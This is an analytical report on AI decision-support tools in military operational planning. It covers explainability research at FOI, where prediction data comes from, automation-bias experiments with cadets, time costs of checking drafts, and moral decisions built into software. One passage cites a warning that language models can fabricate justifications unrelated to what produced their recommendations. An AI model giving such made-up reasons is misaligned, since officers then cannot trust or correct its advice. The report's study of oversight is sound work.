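In June 2025 the Swedish Defence University and its Norwegian counterpart tested a different AI system during Comprehensive Shield, a three-week exercise for master's students at the Norwegian college. FOI did not run this experiment. According to the Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise*, three teams worked on the same scenario. One used NATO's traditional method without AI, one used that method with AI, and one used AI with an approach based on systems thinking and design.

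The university reports more creativity, better support for decisions and less mental strain with AI. One team worked without AI, which is an advantage over what is known of FOI's studies, but each method had only one team, so a difference could mean that one team had better planners. No team used the design approach without AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the approach from that of the tool. The university reports no grades for the plans.

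The most useful result for FOI is that the team planning by NATO's method used the system throughout, while the design team used it less, mainly because the system's format did not suit the way they worked. FOI's tool could have the same problem at a higher headquarters that plans by NATO's method, even if it handles long orders well.

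## How can commanders tell when to trust the advice, and does it save time?

An officer who gets a plan from software has to decide how much of it to check. Checking everything can take as long as doing the work by hand, but without any checks the program is making the decision. FOI's researchers first looked to explanations for a solution, because officers who can see why a program recommends a move can judge whether the reason holds.

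### Readable models and added explanations

In 2018, Svenmarck and colleagues described two ways to make an AI system transparent. One is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. Their example is a medical model that uses such rules to estimate a patient's risk of stroke and performs about as well as other machine-learning methods. A military staff could use the same kind of model to predict which forces will cross a river. It might predict tanks if the ford is shallow and the bank is firm, and infantry otherwise. An officer can see how the rules led to the answer and object to any of them.

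The other way is to keep a model that nobody can read, such as a deep network, and add an explanation afterwards. For a picture, the explanation is often an overlay that marks the areas that contributed most to the answer. The overlay comes from a separate calculation, so it can mislead even when the answer is right. One common method measures how sensitive the answer is to changes in each part of the picture. Svenmarck and colleagues note that this method may highlight the hidden parts of a partly covered object instead of the visible parts.

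Models that people can read when they are small become unreadable as they grow. Svenmarck and colleagues cite earlier work by one of them, Linus Luotsinen, in which models that people can draw as decision trees were hard or impossible to interpret even for toy problems.

FOI's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists four military uses for explanations of deep networks. Users need a correct idea of how their system behaves, specialists may learn new tactics from it, the armed forces must make sure that it obeys the law, and developers need to find faults before it is deployed. The report concludes that existing techniques are useful mainly to developers, and that more research is needed to know whether they help with the other three uses. This is plausible, because a developer can look for patterns across hundreds of explanations, while an officer has only a few minutes to study one.

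### Why box 12 and not box 8?

Svenmarck and colleagues also drew on research into how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They pick out one or two causes and treat an explanation as a conversation. For plans, a program could explain why it chose an action, why another action is impossible, or which later action an earlier one makes possible.

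FOI's battalion software recommends putting one infantry platoon in box 8 and five in box 12. Suppose the commander would rather fight further forward and asks why the program doesn't put three in each. A useful answer, with invented details, would be that three platoons in box 8 would still be digging in when the enemy arrived, and two enemy platoons would break through, whereas the five in box 12 have time to prepare. The commander can then check whether the platoons in box 8 would really be unprepared, and may know that engineers dug positions there last week. A list of what influenced the result, such as arrival times, combat values and the loss table, would be true but useless, because the same things influence every plan.

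Schubert and colleagues do not describe such a function, but it should be easy to add. The program simulates about ten placements a second, so it could try the commander's alternative almost at once and show where the two battles diverge. This would give the program's actual reasons, at least within a simulation where the enemy never changes roads. It could also expose mistakes. For example, an officer who asked why the program had not reinforced a strong position might learn that stronger defenders destroy less of the enemy in the loss table, and would know that something was wrong.

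A language model will also answer the commander's question fluently, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more likely to accept bad recommendations. The model generates its reasons the same way it generates the rest of its text, so they may not be what produced the recommendation. It is safer to ask for something the staff can check without trusting the model, such as the paragraph of the brigade's order that rules out the alternative.

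### Do explanations make people trust the right advice?

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested explanations of an AI's recommendations on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, participants tended to distrust the recommendations, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced this distrust and led participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

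Less distrust is an improvement only if the advice is good. An explanation that made people accept good and bad recommendations alike would also reduce distrust, so the important test is to attach a plausible explanation to a wrong recommendation and count how many people accept it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as evidence that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that get users to verify the answer independently work better.

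### Where the data came from

Git Roxström of FOI and three university researchers doubt that full transparency is possible. Bjurström, Schüler and colleagues argue in their conference slides, *Data quality and analysts’ role in AI enhanced C2*, that users need to know what data a prediction rests on. They distinguish data from simulations built on assumptions, one-sided exercises, two-sided exercises and real combat. A system may use a mixture of these.

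Suppose a program gives an 80% chance that the enemy will cross at the northern ford. The commander sees the same figure whatever data it is based on. If it comes from simulations, it reflects what somebody assumed about the enemy. If it comes from a one-sided exercise, nobody was trying to outwit the defender. In a two-sided exercise somebody was trying to, but that person was probably a Swedish officer. Combat data comes from fighting a real enemy, but perhaps on different ground and with different equipment.

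Past marches are a fair guide to how many vehicles will break down on the next one, but it is much harder to put a number on whether the enemy will fake an attack in the north, because the enemy chooses what to do and may be trying to deceive. Bjurström and colleagues treat these as different kinds of uncertainty and warn against overconfidence in numbers. CSET similarly separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people.

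*Challenges in understanding AI*, by Staffas, Bjurström and Roxström, turns this into advice for officers. Extensive analysis is worthwhile when there is plenty of data, few alternatives and little uncertainty. When uncertainty is very high, intuition and simple rules do at least as well. By this standard, an officer should trust a program's estimate of fuel consumption more than its forecast of the enemy's plan, even if the screen shows the same confidence for both.

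An officer who knows where the data came from still doesn't know how often the advice is right. In Denmark, Trabucco and Larsen's *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (2025) recommends that commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet their legal responsibilities. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) wants to evaluate the people and the software together, including whether their decisions improve with feedback. This would show when a good program makes a staff worse because the officers stop looking at the map, which a test of the software alone would miss.

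### Automation bias and the clock

Automation bias, or relying on a machine without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. An officer may send the reserve to the wrong ford because the software recommended it, or leave a ford unwatched because the software gave no warning.

Time pressure can make both more likely, because checking takes time and skipping it has no immediate consequence. A tool's good record can have the same effect, because after forty correct answers an officer in a hurry has little reason to spend half an hour checking the next one. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

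Stress can also lead people to reject correct advice. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

The FOI studies reviewed do not measure automation bias, so the best evidence comes from elsewhere. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings and tails. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each picture. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, including Sweden,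 who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages are out of all trials with an AI adviser, including those where it was right. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials where the cadet had already given the same correct answer as the AI, and keeping that answer doesn't show distrust. With five easier rounds per cadet and an AI adviser in four of nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials in total, and the analysis includes 516, so it seems to have left out few or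 none.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that the information Trabucco and Larsen want commanders to have would influence trained users. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a commander needs the actual test results, preferably from similar terrain and weather.

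Everyone in the experiment worked under time pressure, so the experiment can't show how much difference that pressure makes. Recognising an aircraft is also much simpler than judging a plan, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

### What speed is good for

Armed forces want speed because the enemy is planning too. In June 2026 the Swedish government announced five billion kronor for technology to make individual soldiers and commanders faster, according to Regeringskansliet's *Stor satsning moderniserar Försvarsmaktens krigföring* (2026). Kahn and colleagues write that in the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used an AI system called Maven to give senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days.

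Deciding faster can also improve a decision, because the staff can wait for more information before making it. Bjurström and colleagues compare a penalty kick in football, where the goalkeeper has to commit before seeing where the ball goes, with a penalty shot in ice hockey, where the goalkeeper can react as the attacker approaches. Suppose scouts can tell which ford the enemy will use 35 minutes before the attack, and the reserve needs 25 minutes to get there. That leaves ten minutes to decide, so a staff that takes eight minutes can wait for the scouts, while one that takes 20 has to guess the ford in advance.

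The case for caution is that people have to keep up with the data and the recommendations. Trabucco and Larsen warn that the volume of data could overwhelm human oversight. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that when recommendations come faster than people can question them, they have less opportunity to deliberate, and human judgement may become a procedure. This claim is argued rather than measured, but it fits the pressure on an officer who has to check a draft before a deadline.

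### Sixty minutes by hand

In an invented example, an officer needs 60 minutes to write an order by hand, and software can draft it in 10. The software saves time only if the officer can check and correct the draft in less than 50 minutes. The officer saves 15 minutes if this takes 35 minutes, but loses five if it takes 55.

Even a model that produced the draft instantly would save only another ten minutes, while cutting the check from 55 minutes to 35 would save twenty. Explanations could help if they make checking quicker, for instance by putting the relevant paragraph of the brigade's order next to each task in the draft.

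Bad drafts can also cancel the time saved. Suppose checking takes 35 minutes, but one draft in four is so poor that the officer then has to rewrite the order by hand. Three orders take 45 minutes each and the fourth takes 105, so the average is 60 minutes, the same as writing by hand. The greater risk, which the average doesn't show, is running out of time on a single order. With two hours until the deadline, a bad draft leaves 15 minutes for everything else.

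An officer who doesn't check the advice finishes in ten minutes and saves 50. Participants in FOI's language-model studies already found checking too slow, and under a deadline they would have a strong reason to cut it short. If a test measured only time, the officer who skipped the check would score best.

### More machines to command

Even if software saves the staff time, automation elsewhere can add to the commander's work. *UNI-KASS* describes a board game for mechanised warfare that FOI used to study this. Officers move units across hexagonal tiles of different terrain, and administrators use probabilities to determine which units the opponent detects and how fights end.

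In *Consequences for Command and Control of Semi-Autonomous Systems for Mechanized Warfare*, Oskarsson, Svenmarck and colleagues report on four workshops, each with three to seven officers from the Swedish Land Warfare Centre. One question was whether a platoon, a company or a battalion should control unmanned vehicles. The same warning, "Commander heavily loaded", appears on the slides for all three. One option was to treat the vehicles as another platoon, with the commander giving general orders and an operator handling the details.

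That moves much of the work to the operator, so Oskarsson and colleagues consider functions such as automatic navigation and target detection necessary for using the vehicles efficiently. But in a workshop that compared current and more advanced autonomy, the differences were small. The officers questioned how the ground vehicles positioned themselves, and an officer who doubts a vehicle's position has to spend time checking it. The ground vehicles also needed their own terrain analysis because their speed and off-road capacity differ from those of crewed vehicles. In the game, a medium-sized ground vehicle moves two tiles, while an infantry fighting vehicle moves four.

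These impressions come from a few officers playing with vehicles that mostly do not exist yet, so they can't show how heavy the workload would be in the field. But they suggest that automating a vehicle's movements still leaves commanders with a good deal of work. Oskarsson and colleagues list how to divide tasks and decision rights as one of the unknowns.

### Fewer moral decisions

In an FOI press release quoted by Nordic Defence Sector, Edward Tjörnhammar said that humans make fewer moral decisions as more decisions in the chain become autonomous, and called this a central challenge. This can happen even when a person makes the final choice. FOI's battalion software ranks plans by a formula that weights surviving enemy strength 5.5 times as heavily as the battalion's own. That ratio reflects a judgement about how many of one's own soldiers to risk to stop the enemy, which the researchers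 made before any battle. A commander who picks one of the resulting plans may never know about it. The software could show the ratio and let the commander change it before it searches for plans.

Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected combatants. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted beforehand. If so, setting those levels was an important moral decision, and slowing down the operators would not have changed it.

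Giving people more information as they decide may not be enough either. *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, published by the Australian Army Research Centre, describes experiments in which people made decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. They did not necessarily take the AI tool's data into account, so an on-screen warning about civilians might not change an officer's decision.
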